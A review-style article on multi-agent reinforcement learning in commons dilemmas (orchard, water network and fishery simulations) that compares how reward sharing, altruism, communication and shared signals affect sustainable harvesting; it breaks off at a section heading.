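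To measure what an agent gained by shooting, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that had learned to use the beam with agents that had not. By episode 3,000, an agent earned more by shooting, regardless of how many others shot. If every agent follows that incentive, they all shoot, but the group's yield was highest when seven did not.

So the good scores came from incompetence in the early episodes and from exclusion in the late ones. The agents did not agree to hold back at either stage. Perolat and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, that trial-and-error learning may sometimes be enough to solve commons problems without negotiation. That is fair for the group's total. But the agents never settled on how to share the apples, and the beam was a poor substitute for a response to overharvesting. They learned to fire it because it removed competitors, and it removes restrained neighbours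 as well as greedy ones.

Two further experiments show when the same kind of learner does leave apples unpicked. In one, a single agent played alone on a small map where even a random agent sometimes picks every apple. It learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing, which shows it could learn the delayed benefit of leaving apples when no other agent could take them.

In the other experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It took over part of the map, drove the others out and harvested sustainably inside its territory. The eleven unarmed agents generally exhausted the rest of the map and earned less. The armed agent's restraint depended on keeping the others out, because that meant the apples it left were still there when it came back.

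Walls had a similar effect when every agent was armed. Inequality rose on maps whose regions had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. On the map where one region was also more fertile, the other agents never caught up.

### A recovery that depends on the learning algorithm

In August 2026, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*. With deep Q-learning they reproduced the collapse and the recovery, although they show only one run. They also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer and now more common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO agents rewarded for their own apples stripped the orchard and never recovered, even with other settings and much longer training.

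Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the two algorithms learn from different data. A deep Q-learner stores old experiences and keeps learning from them, while PPO learns only from recent play, which contains no healthy orchards once every agent is greedy. They did not test this explanation, for example by giving PPO a memory of earlier episodes.

PPO agents also stripped the orchard in other experiments. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained seven selfish PPO agents, which together picked only 211 apples in 1,000 steps. The average apple was picked at step 46. Firing was less attractive in this version, where a shot takes 1 from the shooter's reward and a hit takes 50 from the target's. But the failure depends on group size. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025)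 trained a PPO agent alone and then added others one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five runs, while groups of five to seven exhausted it.

### Making agents care about one another's apples

If selfish agents overharvest, one remedy is to change what they want. The best-known attempt is *inequity aversion*, which Hughes and colleagues applied to such games in 2018, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The idea comes from behavioural economics. Each agent keeps a running total eᵢ of every agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade, and loses reward whenever the totals differ:

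uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, n is the number of agents, and the sums run over the others. The weight α sets how much an agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Of the three things that lasting cooperation needs, the formula most directly encourages an even split. It can also lead agents to respond to overharvesting, because an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to shoot one that takes more.

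Both parts of inequity aversion can go wrong. Suppose an agent picks one apple while nobody else picks any, and the running total keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. The penalties for being ahead then add up to about 10β. If β is above 0.1, they exceed the apple's reward, so the agent does better to leave it. If every agent does the same, they all avoid inequality by picking nothing. Mohamed and colleagues report that inequity-averse agents with access to one another's rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The group's average return was −1,935, roughly what it would be with 38 hits per episode and no apples picked. Results varied enormously between runs, so that average is only a rough guide.

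Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a concern for fairness with altruism. (They posted the paper in July 2026, although its conference header is from 2022.) With two agents, each one maximises

u = (αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R₁ is its own future return and R₂ its partner's. In this formula α is the weight on its own return, and lowering ρ makes unequal returns less attractive. In the orchard, Wei and colleagues set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.6, which makes the agents very generous. Such an agent would rather have 2 apples and leave 18 to its partner than have 10 each (the formula gives 11.9 for the first split and 10 for the second). With preferences like these, each agent could end up leaving the apples to the other.

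In practice, the pair did not do this. They picked 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for a pair with a team reward, 0.49 for a selfish pair and 0.43 for an inequity-averse pair. Altruism seems to account for most of the gain. When Wei and colleagues varied the fairness setting in groups of five, it made little difference except at an extreme value, and even then yields declined during training. The main benefit was therefore a larger total harvest, since the selfish pair already scored 0.99 on equality. The researchers acknowledge that their agents tend not to punish free riders. The comparison is also a limited test, based on one random seed and only two agents. The PPO agents of Willis and colleagues kept the orchard going at that group size without any help.

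All these methods let agents read one another's rewards, which Mohamed and colleagues consider unrealistic. In their October 2026 paper, an agent sees what the others do and observe, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same model to estimate what it would have received in their place. For altruistic agents in the orchard, this worked best when the estimates went into the policy update instead of the reward. PPO strengthens an action when the agent does better than expected. The modified update also counts whether the others do better than expected, so stripping a patch is reinforced less when it worsens their prospects.

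The table shows averages over eight runs with seven agents. Returns are apples minus any penalties from shooting.

| What the agents care about | Group return | Poorest agent's return | Average step of picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 211 | 28 | 46 |
| Own reward, rescaled | 302 | 31 | 108 |
| Own and others' estimated rewards | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Own and others' true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |
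| Inequity aversion with true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 88 |

Altruists using estimated rewards roughly doubled the selfish group's yield. They still picked most of their apples early, since steady harvesting would put the average pick at about step 500. Some of the gain may not come from altruism, because rescaling the agents' own rewards, with no information about anyone else, raised the yield to 302 and left the poorest agent better off than under any other method in the table.

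The altruists that knew the others' true rewards collected more, but one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. The other six averaged about 16 each, roughly half of what each selfish agent got from a depleted orchard. This split resembles the fishery example in which one agent takes the whole yield and four take nothing, although here no agent set out to exploit the others. Altruism also gives an agent little reason to drive off an overharvester.

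Too much concern for others can also produce over-restraint. In another version, Mohamed and colleagues put the estimates into the reward and added a forecast of what the others would earn later. With all but the smallest weight they tried, the altruistic agents stopped harvesting. This may be because a full orchard raises everyone's forecast earnings, so agents can earn that part of their reward by leaving the apples alone. In a larger group of nine agents, all but one of the socially motivated methods the researchers compared collapsed.

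### How much reward agents need to share

Willis and colleagues measured how strong an interest in others has to be. In their *reward exchange*, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i ends up with

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) Σ Rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. At s = 1 the agents are selfish, and at s = 1/n they have a team reward. The *self-interest level* is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. A low level means that the agents have to give away most of their reward before cooperation pays.

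A simplified calculation shows why sharing helps. Suppose that picking an apple now destroys D later apples, which n agents would have picked in equal numbers. The picker keeps a fraction s of its apple and loses D/n from the later harvest. Sharing doesn't change that loss, because every agent loses the same amount. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains by leaving the apple only if D is greater than sn. Seven selfish agents (s = 1) would therefore spare an apple only if picking it destroyed more than seven others. With a team reward (s = 1/7), they would spare it if picking it destroyed more than one.

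To estimate the level in practice, Willis and colleagues started with seven PPO agents that had already learned to strip the orchard, and lowered s in steps. They looked for the largest s at which the yield was not significantly below the best they measured. At s = 0.33 the agents picked an average of 295 apples in a 2,000-step episode, though runs varied widely. At s = 0.29 they picked 540, and all five runs had recovered. The threshold lies between these values, so agents have to give away about 70% of their rewards. At 0.29 an agent still values an apple it picks two and a half times as much as one picked by any other agent. It would leave an apple if picking it destroyed more than about two others.

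Starting from greedy policies makes this a demanding test. When training started with agents that had learned alone, they also reached good yields with slightly less sharing, but more slowly. Sharing everything equally did not work best in either the orchard or a second game, in which agents clean a river. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn what its actions achieve, which would ease the credit-assignment problem that team rewards created in the fishery.

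Reward exchange improves the total, but not to the best possible level. Even with a team reward, seven agents picked fewer apples than one agent picked alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would be better off if one agent harvested and the other six stayed idle in an empty corner. That plan works only because the harvester shares its reward. If the exchange is an actual payment, it also makes the split more even. At s = 0.29, it reduces the difference between any two agents' rewards to about 18% of what it was.

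The exchange has no way to respond to an agent that breaks the agreement. When the researchers mixed restrained agents with greedy ones, an agent always picked more apples by being greedy than it would have by restraining itself, however many of the others held back. Only the exchange gives it an incentive to hold back, so something outside the game has to enforce the payments.

### Learning a reward from whole episodes

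The method that Caftory and colleagues propose for the PPO agents leaves it to a learning program to work out which actions deserve a reward. After each episode, a scoring rule rates the whole group, for instance by its efficiency. A *reward model*, a neural network that all the agents share, then learns to predict rewards for individual actions that add up to more in the better episodes. If the predicted rewards in episodes x and y add up to S(x) and S(y), the model's estimate of the chance that x was the better one is

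P = e^S(x) / (e^S(x) + e^S(y)).

Training adjusts the predictions so that these estimates fit the actual rankings as closely as possible. Meanwhile, each agent learns from the predicted reward for its own actions and no longer from the apples.

This lifted the PPO agents out of the tragedy of the commons in both versions the researchers tried. In one, the reward model compares the combined experience of all five agents. It learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it than for eating one surrounded by four, without being given the regrowth rule. In the other, the model compares individual agents' experiences but labels each with the whole group's ranking. This model did not learn the distinction, but the agents' yields still recovered, so a lower reward for eating lone apples cannot fully explain the recovery.

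Scoring by efficiency alone improves the total but does not guarantee a fair split. In the version based on individual agents, equality declined steadily during training. When the researchers scored episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality, both versions ended with high equality and no loss of efficiency.

Caftory and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They tested it in one game, with agents that tend to learn similar policies and an error-free scoring rule based on the whole episode. They did not test how the trained agents respond to a newcomer that takes everything it can, though other researchers have since added such exploiters to the same kind of orchard. Including peace in the score may weaken that response, because the reward model then learns to favour non-violent actions, and the agents can drive the newcomer off only with the beam.

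## A water network: cooperation measured as a percentage of restraint

In the orchard, untrained agents looked cooperative because they harvested slowly. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperation as restraint in a simulated water supply. It records the percentage of the time each agent kept its valve shut and uses that figure to classify agents as cooperators or defectors.

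### Four valves on one plant

Four agents draw water from a treatment plant, each for a different user, such as industry or agriculture. At each step, an agent either opens its valve, which delivers 0.025 units of water, or shuts it. The plant starts with 0.5 units and gains a fixed amount c per step. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends immediately if the plant runs dry. Each agent sees the water level and how much it has delivered so far.

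Unlike fish and apples, the water returns at the same rate however much is left, so the yield is simply c. Four open valves draw 0.1 units per step. The level therefore holds steady when the agents keep their valves shut for an average share of the time equal to

R = 1 − c/0.1.

Pretorius and colleagues call this share *restraint*. They trained agents at seven refill rates. The break-even levels below come from the formula, not from the study's results.

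| Water added per step | Valves the inflow can keep open | Break-even restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 0.088 | 3.5 | 12% |
| 0.077 | 3.1 | 23% |
| 0.065 | 2.6 | 35% |
| 0.053 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.042 | 1.7 | 58% |
| 0.030 | 1.2 | 70% |

Over a full episode, the starting reserve lowers these figures by only half a percentage point. A group well below its break-even level runs the plant dry, while one well above it ends the episode with unused water.

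### What the agents share

All the agents learn by advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method in which one neural network chooses actions and a second estimates the expected reward. The study compared seven versions, which differ in what an agent receives from its neighbours in the network. Six come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020), which compared them on controlling traffic lights and convoys of cars.

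| Algorithm | What an agent receives from its neighbours |
|---|---|
| IA2C | Nothing |
| NA2C | Their observations and actions |
| FPrint | The same, plus their latest policies |
| ConseNet | The same as NA2C; in training, it also averages its reward-estimating network with theirs |
| CommNet | Learned messages, averaged together |
| DIAL | Learned messages, encoded and then added up |
| NeurComm | Learned messages, kept separate, plus their latest policies |

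Pretorius and colleagues count only the last three as communicating. In these, training corrections pass back through the channel from receiver to sender, so the sender's network learns to send messages that improve the receiver's results.

An agent's reward is the water it delivers plus a weight α times the water its neighbours deliver. In the main experiments α was 0.1, so an agent that took a unit of water from a neighbour gained one unit of reward and lost only a tenth of a unit.

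### Why agents without messages held back more

As expected, agents showed little restraint when water was plentiful. Differences appeared at low refill rates, where communicating agents shut their valves less often than the others. When the rate fell from 0.042 to 0.03, restraint dropped sharply in IA2C, NA2C and FPrint. Pretorius and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons among agents that could not learn restraint under extreme scarcity.

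They suggest that the gap at low rates arises because restraint can substitute for communication. Agents that cannot coordinate may each have to hold back more to keep the plant from running dry, while communicating agents can draw closer to the limit. At a rate of 0.042, for example, the inflow supports between one and two open valves. Agents that could agree on a schedule would keep that many open at every step, but agents acting independently will sometimes all open their valves at once and need a reserve to survive those steps.

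That reserve can be small, though. All four agents see the water level, and together they can never draw more than 0.1 units in a step. If each opens its valve only when the plant holds more than 0.1 units, the plant never runs dry and nearly all the water reaches a user. Well-trained agents therefore have little need to hold back much more just because they can't communicate. If poor coordination does explain the gap, the agents probably have difficulty learning compatible rules.

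The results with other reward weights also complicate the suggestion. When α was 0, most of the non-communicating algorithms showed very little restraint at any refill rate. They still had no messages to help them coordinate, so a lack of messages alone cannot make agents hold back. When α was 1, communicating agents again showed less restraint at low refill rates, but only slightly.

Low restraint among communicating agents could also mean that they overused the water. Distinguishing this from coordination requires knowing how long the plant lasted and how much water was left. If the agents are coordinating, they should keep the plant running just as long, deliver more water and leave less behind. If they are overusing the water, their episodes should end early.

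A second test would be to scramble the messages after training. If the agents keep drawing the same amount of water for just as long, the messages were not coordinating their play, although they may still have helped during training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control* (2023) describes related measures, including one based on how much a sender's message has in common with the receiver's action. There is already some reason to suspect that training has an effect. ConseNet agents exchange no learned messages, yet Pretorius and colleagues found that their equilibria resembled those of the communicating agents, a similarity they attribute to averaging the networks. One NeurIPS reviewer of the Pretorius paper (2020) called the added analyses more "descriptive" than "causal" and asked for tests of why communication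 changes the agents' incentives.

At 0.03, cooperation still benefited the group greatly, although another reviewer attributed the breakdown there to conditions so bad that cooperation was no longer worthwhile. If all four valves stay open, the plant empties in about seven steps and each valve delivers less than 0.2 units, while careful use delivers about 7.6 units each over a full episode. The reviewer has a point about a single agent, because if the other three never shut their valves, the plant runs dry within about a dozen steps whatever the fourth does. But the same is true at 0.042 (in about fifteen steps), where the agents did show restraint.

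The breakdown may instead begin early in training. Agents that open their valves at random half the time draw 0.05 units per step. The plant can sustain that at a refill rate of 0.053, but it lasts only about 60 steps on average at 0.042 and 25 at 0.03, so agents at the lowest rate rarely experience the later rewards that restraint would bring. Researchers could check this by training agents at 0.042 and then at 0.03. If the agents stayed restrained after the switch, the original failure was in learning, but if they went back to draining the plant, incentives would be the likelier cause.

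### Turning percentages into players

In the second half of the study, Pretorius and colleagues tested the trained policies together in 100-step episodes at a refill rate of 0.055. They labelled a policy "cooperating" if its restraint was above 35% and "defecting" if it was below 25%.

At that refill rate, the break-even level is 45%. The starting reserve lowers it to 40% over the 100-step test, which is still above the cut-off for cooperation. Four agents that shut their valves 35% of the time would empty the plant after 50 steps. The label also has no upper limit, so an agent that never opened its valve would score 100% and count as cooperating, although its users would get no water.

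The defecting label has a different problem. The researchers varied the refill rate in training to obtain both kinds of policy, expecting plentiful water to produce defectors and scarce water to produce cooperators. An agent trained at a refill rate of 0.1 never has a reason to shut its valve, because four open valves cannot lower the water level. If it then drains a plant that refills more slowly, it may be applying a habit that was harmless in training.

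Chu and colleagues had a similar problem with a measure that didn't match its purpose. They trained traffic-light controllers to shorten queues on a road network modelled on Monaco. The communicating controllers blocked short entry roads, which kept cars out of the network with only a small queue, but delays at intersections rose quickly.

After assigning the labels, Pretorius and colleagues used *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which builds a simplified game from simulation results. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) explains that the method extends game theory to settings too complicated to model by hand. In the simplified game, each agent chooses once between a cooperating policy and a defecting one. The researchers ran groups with every available mix of the two and recorded the average payoffs R_c(n) for a cooperator and R_d(n) for a defector when n of the four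 agents cooperate.

An agent in a group with n cooperators gains by switching to defection if

R_d(n − 1) > R_c(n).

A mix of cooperators and defectors is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent gains by switching strategy. Pretorius and colleagues call the situation a social dilemma if an agent does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when defectors exploit it, but can still gain by defecting in some mixes.

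By this test, six of the seven algorithms produced a social dilemma at α = 0.1. IA2C had one equilibrium with two cooperators and two defectors, and another with four cooperators, where the group's payoff was highest. With most of the algorithms, an agent did better by cooperating unless the other three all cooperated, in which case it did better by defecting. In NeurComm groups, an agent did better by cooperating however many of the others cooperated.

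DIAL and CommNet reached equilibria that gave the group its highest average payoff but divided the water unequally between cooperators and defectors. A group already draining the plant cannot raise its total by drawing faster, because it would lose later refills. If a group gains when a defector replaces a cooperator, the four cooperators were probably leaving water unused. The same pattern appeared at α = 1 with IA2C, NA2C and FPrint, where groups did best with a mix of cooperators and defectors. Some of the agents labelled cooperative may therefore have been drawing too little water.

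NeurComm's result is the most encouraging, but it depends on the reward weight α. At α = 0, only DIAL and CommNet had an equilibrium of full cooperation that was best for both the individual and the group. The incentive to cooperate at α = 0.1 may also have been weak, because a reviewer of the submitted version noticed that NeurComm's cooperators and defectors earned about the same. Pretorius and colleagues also scored the groups on three of the measures that Perolat and colleagues used in the orchard. Four cooperating NeurComm agents did better on total reward and sustainability than four cooperating agents using the other communicating algorithms, but they shared the reward less equally.

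Some payoff estimates are also uncertain. Pretorius and colleagues acknowledge that a few are based on samples with no variation, in effect a single observation. In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) propose a more thorough procedure that treats each algorithm as a strategy and builds many such games from different random training runs to show how much the conclusions vary. Group size may matter too. The same reviewer argued that if the payoff curves kept their shape in a larger group, the equilibria of DIAL and CommNet would move away from the group's best outcome, while NeurComm's would not.

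### Two policies with 45% restraint

A group's average restraint over a long episode determines how much water the group draws. Comparing that amount with the refill rate shows whether the group is using too much or too little. But the average does not show when the agents hold back, who gets the water or what happens if conditions change.

The table compares two groups of four agents at a refill rate of 0.055, first over 1,000 steps and then under three changes. In one group, each agent shuts its valve at random on 45% of steps. In the other, each agent follows the rule described earlier and opens its valve only when the plant holds more than 0.1 units, which also keeps the group's valves shut 45% of the time in the long run. Agents that took turns could reach a similar figure.

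| Situation | Random restraint | Restraint when the level is low |
|---|---|---|
| Refill rate 0.055 | 45%; runs dry in about half of episodes | 45%; never runs dry |
| Refill rate falls to 0.042 | 45%; runs dry after about 40 steps | 58%; never runs dry |
| Refill rate rises to 0.1 | 45%; leaves almost half the water unused | 0%; uses all the inflow |
| Refill rate 0.055, one agent never shuts its valve | 45% for the other three; runs dry after about 45 steps | 60% for the other three; never runs dry |

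The study would count both policies as cooperating, and its 100-step test would seldom distinguish them, because the random group would run out of water within 100 steps in only about one episode in twenty. When the refill rate rises to 0.1, the agents that watch the water level show no restraint, although they follow the same rule as before and make full use of the water.

In the last row, watching the level saves the plant, but the exploiter gets two and a half times as much water as each of the others. Agents that see their neighbours' observations could in principle do better, because those observations include how much water each neighbour has delivered, which could help an agent tell an exploiter from a fall in the refill rate. As in the fishery, though, the agent could retaliate only by taking more itself. Pretorius and colleagues mixed cooperators with defectors and reported the payoffs,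 but not whether the cooperators changed how they used their valves.

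## A fishery where agents learn to take turns

Agents that draw on a scarce supply can either all hold back a little at every step or take turns. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), reinforcement learners in a simulated fishery learned to take turns after the researchers gave them a shared clock. Although the clock carried no information about the fish, groups that could see it kept the stock alive in many settings where groups without it wiped the fish out.

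### Fish that get harder to catch as they thin out

At each step, every agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. If the efforts add up to E, the group catches

H = q(s)E, with q(s) = s/(2S),

where s is the current stock and S is the *equilibrium stock*, the level at which the fish settle if nobody catches any. The factor q is the catch per unit of effort. It falls in proportion to the stock, so an agent that works equally hard among half as many fish catches half as much. A group with total effort E therefore takes the same fraction of the stock, E/(2S), however many fish there are.

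The fish that remain, x = s − H, then grow to

F(x) = x · e^(r(1 − x/S)).

The main experiments use a growth rate of r = 1, at which a very small stock multiplies by about 2.7 per step and a stock at S stays the same. Each agent's reward is its own catch.

Suppose all N agents fish at full effort on every step, so that they take a fraction N/(2S) each time. A thin stock can make up the loss only if they take less than 1 − e^(−r) of it, which is 63% at r = 1. Solving for S gives the *limit of sustainable harvesting*,

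S = e^r N / (2(e^r − 1)) ≈ 0.79N.

If the equilibrium stock is above this limit, the agents cannot exhaust the fish even at full effort. At S = N/2, they take the whole stock in one step if they all fish at full effort. The researchers call this stock level the *limit of immediate depletion*. At r = 1, it is 63% of the first limit.

Between the two limits, full effort depletes the stock over many steps, and below the lower limit it does so in one step. For example, with eight agents and an equilibrium stock at 40% of the limit of sustainable harvesting, the model's equations put the most productive average effort at 27%. An average effort that stays above 40% eventually wipes out the fish, and a single step at 63% wipes them out immediately. To find the 27% level, the agents all have to try different efforts at the same time. As in the water network, groups that collapse early miss the later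 rewards of restraint. The researchers add that the chance of an update in the right direction falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

Each agent also observes only its own last effort and catch, not the stock or the other agents. An agent that has just fished could work out the stock from its catch per unit of effort, but one that has just rested cannot, because its effort and catch were both zero.

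The researchers argue that independent learners in this position either deplete the stock or act conservatively and catch little. The team-rewarded agents in the GovSim fishery were similarly conservative, leaving room for one another's random catches.

### A clock unrelated to the fish

The remedy is to show every agent the same number at each step, for instance in a repeating cycle from 1 to 4. The starting number is random in each episode, and agents can ignore the signal. Because they all see the same number, they can use it to coordinate their efforts without communicating. The researchers compare this to shepherds who graze their flocks on particular days of the week.

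The idea is part of wider research on conventions. Danassis (2022), in *Scalable Multi-agent Coordination and Resource Sharing*, describes how rational agents can use an arbitrary signal to learn a *correlated equilibrium* for access to crowded resources. In this equilibrium, each agent does best by following the signal as long as the others do too.

The fishery experiments used groups of 2 to 64 agents, each with its own neural network trained by PPO, the algorithm that failed to recover in the apple orchard, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each episode started with the stock at S and lasted up to 500 steps, and training lasted up to 5,000 episodes. The researchers varied the equilibrium stock from 20% to 120% of the limit of sustainable harvesting and repeated each setting eight times. They compared two signals, one with as many values as there were agents and one that was constant and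 so carried no information.

Agents with a signal learned to take turns. In one group of four, agents 1 and 3 fished on the first and third values of the signal, and agents 2 and 4 fished on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished on every step at about 40% effort. Larger groups showed a similar split. At the scarcest stock that groups of eight could sustain with a signal, 61% of the agents were nearly idle and 30% fished at close to full effort. Groups of eight without a signal needed a larger stock to survive, at which about 84% of the agents fished at moderate effort.

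The table shows some of the results. Its last column is calculated from the model's equations, which allow a sustainable catch of at most 0.33S per step.

| Agents | Stock, as % of sustainable limit | Steps survived, without → with signal | Group's catch, without → with signal | Largest lasting catch over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 500 → 500 | 122 → 112 | 131 |
| 8 | 40 | 11 → 491 | 5 → 160 | 418 |
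| 8 | 50 | 482 → 500 | 142 → 194 | 523 |
| 32 | 70 | 71 → 500 | 34 → 197 | 2,927 |
| 64 | 90 | 53 → 500 | 101 → 1,517 | 7,526 |
| 64 | 120 | 500 → 500 | 8,368 → 9,901 | 10,035 |

The signal widened the range of stocks that groups could sustain by 46% on average, and it mattered most in large groups. In groups of 8 to 64, it raised the total catch by an average of 258%, but the median increase was 19%. The average is misleading because four of the 44 settings account for three-quarters of it. In those four, the stock either collapsed without the signal and lasted with it, or was nearly exhausted without it and productive with it.

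With the signal, training was about 13% faster at or below the sustainable limit and about 14% slower above it. The signal had little effect on fairness, since the Gini coefficient was never much above 0.08 with or without it. Agents relied on the signal most when fish were scarce but could still be harvested sustainably. When fish were plentiful, or so scarce that every group failed, the signal hardly influenced what agents did.

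The number of signal values doesn't have to match the number of agents. With 32 agents and stocks at 70% to 90% of the limit, a signal with 16 values raised the catch by an average of 263%, one with 32 values by 341% and one with 48 values by 474%. Signals with 23 and 41 values also helped, although neither number divides evenly among 32 agents. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more. With DDPG, an older policy-gradient method, the researchers found no sustainable policies in any setting, with or without the signal.

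### Survivors that fished too hard

In the study, a strategy counts as sustainable if the stock stays above 0.0001 for all 500 steps. A group can pass that test with so few fish left that it catches almost nothing. The 32 agents in the table survived with the signal, but they caught only 7% of what the fishery could have yielded.

The reported efforts suggest that the agents fished too hard, not that they were too restrained. In this fishery, the largest lasting catch comes when the group takes 43% of the stock per step. Nearly 20 of the 32 agents fished at two-thirds effort or more, and another five to six at one-third or more. Even at the lowest efforts that fit those counts, the group would have taken 42% of the stock per step, which would have given nearly the largest lasting catch. To end up with 7% of that catch, they must have fished much harder and kept the stock thin. The eight agents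 without a signal at 50% of the limit also fished too hard, though they were conservative compared with full effort.

The signal moved many groups from collapse to survival, but often left them overfishing. It worked best in large groups near or above the sustainable limit. At 120% of that limit, 64 agents without the signal all fished at full effort and got 83% of the largest sustainable catch, compared with 99% when they had the signal.

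### When taking turns beats fishing a little

A lake with two agents and an equilibrium stock of 1 illustrates what taking turns can achieve. The lake is exactly at the limit of immediate depletion, because two agents fishing at full effort take all the fish, while one takes half.

| What the two agents do on every step | Fraction taken | Stock settles at | Group's catch per step |
|---|---|---|---|
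| Both fish at 10% effort | 10% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Both fish at 43% effort | 43% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| One fishes at full effort, the other rests, then they swap | 50% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Both fish at 60% effort | 60% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Both fish at full effort | 100% | 0 | 1 once, then nothing |

Taking turns brings in three times as much as steady fishing at 10% effort and more than twice as much as steady fishing at 60%. Only a steady effort between about 35% and 50% brings in more. Taking turns may be easier to learn, because an agent has to settle only when to fish and when to rest, while steady fishing requires both agents to find an effort within a narrow range without seeing each other or the stock. Alternating has no biological advantage, since two agents at half effort take exactly the same fraction of the stock as one at full effort.

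Taking turns won't improve on the right steady effort if agents can find it. Over a long run the total catch equals the total growth, and growth per step, F(x) − x, is largest when the agents leave 0.43 in the lake. A schedule that sometimes leaves more and sometimes less produces less growth. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (Hening, 2019) proves a related result for fisheries with random fluctuations. If the catch depends only on the current stock, its long-run average cannot exceed the best steady catch in the matching model without fluctuations. The rule that can reach this maximum is to rest while the stock is below a threshold and catch everything above it. Consistent with this, the study's two-agent groups at 50% of the sustainable limit got 94% of the largest lasting catch without a signal, and the signal reduced this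 to 85%.

Agents need to rest when even one agent's full effort is too much for the stock. In another experiment with the same stock, two agents saw a signal with three values. They took turns fishing on the first two values and both rested on the third. One agent at full effort takes 63% of this stock, exactly the fraction at which a thin stock stops recovering, so the fish would have dwindled away if the two had alternated at full effort without a break. With the rest step, the equations give a lasting catch at 90% of the maximum.

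Longer closures can be profitable in models with different costs and growth patterns. For a halibut fishery, *Playing games against nature* (2012) calculated that periodic closures followed by large harvests would earn about 35% more than taking a constant 13% of the stock each year. Such closures would be acceptable in practice only if areas took turns closing, so that some fish reached the market every year.

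Agents also can't detect a bad year from a clock, so those that follow it take the same fraction of the fish whatever the stock. Hening shows that random fluctuations lower the largest fraction that fishers can safely take. If regrowth in the simulated fishery were equally likely to be half or one and a half times as large, that fraction would fall from 63% to about 58%.

### Fishing out of turn

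Turn-taking lets a group divide the fishing over time. If turns are equally frequent and the stock is steady, agents of equal skill also get equal catches. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021) extends the fishery to harvesters of unequal skill, for whom equal turns would bring unequal catches. Turn-taking doesn't include any response to an agent that fishes during someone else's turn.

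In the two-agent lake, if an agent also fishes at full effort on its partner's turn, the two empty the lake. The agent gets one extra catch of 0.31 but loses a lasting average of 0.15 per step. With an equilibrium stock of 1.5, however, an agent gains by fishing on its partner's turns. Each agent averages 0.22 per step if both keep to their turns. If one starts fishing on every step, its average rises to 0.26 and its partner's falls to 0.15, while the stock survives. If the partner then does the same, together they take two-thirds of the fish on each step and the stock slowly collapses.

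In larger groups, as in the GovSim fishery for reinforcement learners, agents could tell that fish had become scarcer but not who was responsible. The study measured outcomes in the last episodes of training, when every agent still fished with the partners it had trained with, so the results do not show how well a convention holds up when a newcomer ignores the clock.

Agents may keep to their turns more reliably when others can see who does what. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), learning agents with a built-in concern for reputation played the river-cleaning game mentioned earlier. They took turns much more when others could identify them. Among both agents and humans, groups that took turns more earned more. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) lets agents see one another's catches, as the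 original GovSim does, and adds a list of banned agents.

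## One key for several doors: learning to hand back a shared object

An agent taking turns at a lake can help the others just by not fishing, but an agent holding a shared tool also has to hand it over. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this extra step in a small task. Nine learning algorithms failed at it, although the giver loses nothing by handing over the tool and can triple its reward.

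Two agents, one key and two locked doors start at random positions on a four-by-four grid. An agent can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it or open a door, and it sees only the three-by-three patch around it. Each agent can open its own door only while holding the key, and earns a reward of 0.5 for doing so. Once both doors are open, each agent gets another 1.0 and the episode ends. If they don't open both, it ends after 150 steps.

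If one agent uses the key and drops it, and the other then uses it too, each earns 1.5 in total. If the first agent keeps the key after using it, it earns 0.5 and its partner earns nothing. Restraint alone achieves little here, because an agent that never touches the key lets its partner earn 0.5, but its own door stays shut and neither gets the collective reward. If both leave the key alone, they earn nothing.

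An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it and put it down. Malenfant and Richards therefore call dropping the key a *hidden gift*. They named the task after Manitokan, effigies where Plains Indigenous peoples of North America left goods for others.

A key does not regrow or wear out with use. Agents have no stock to preserve and no yield to work out, so the task is relevant to giving but not to managing a resource. The agents' interests also do not conflict once the first door is open. A purely selfish agent that understood the task would then drop the key, because it is worthless to its holder.

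### Why agents stop dropping the key

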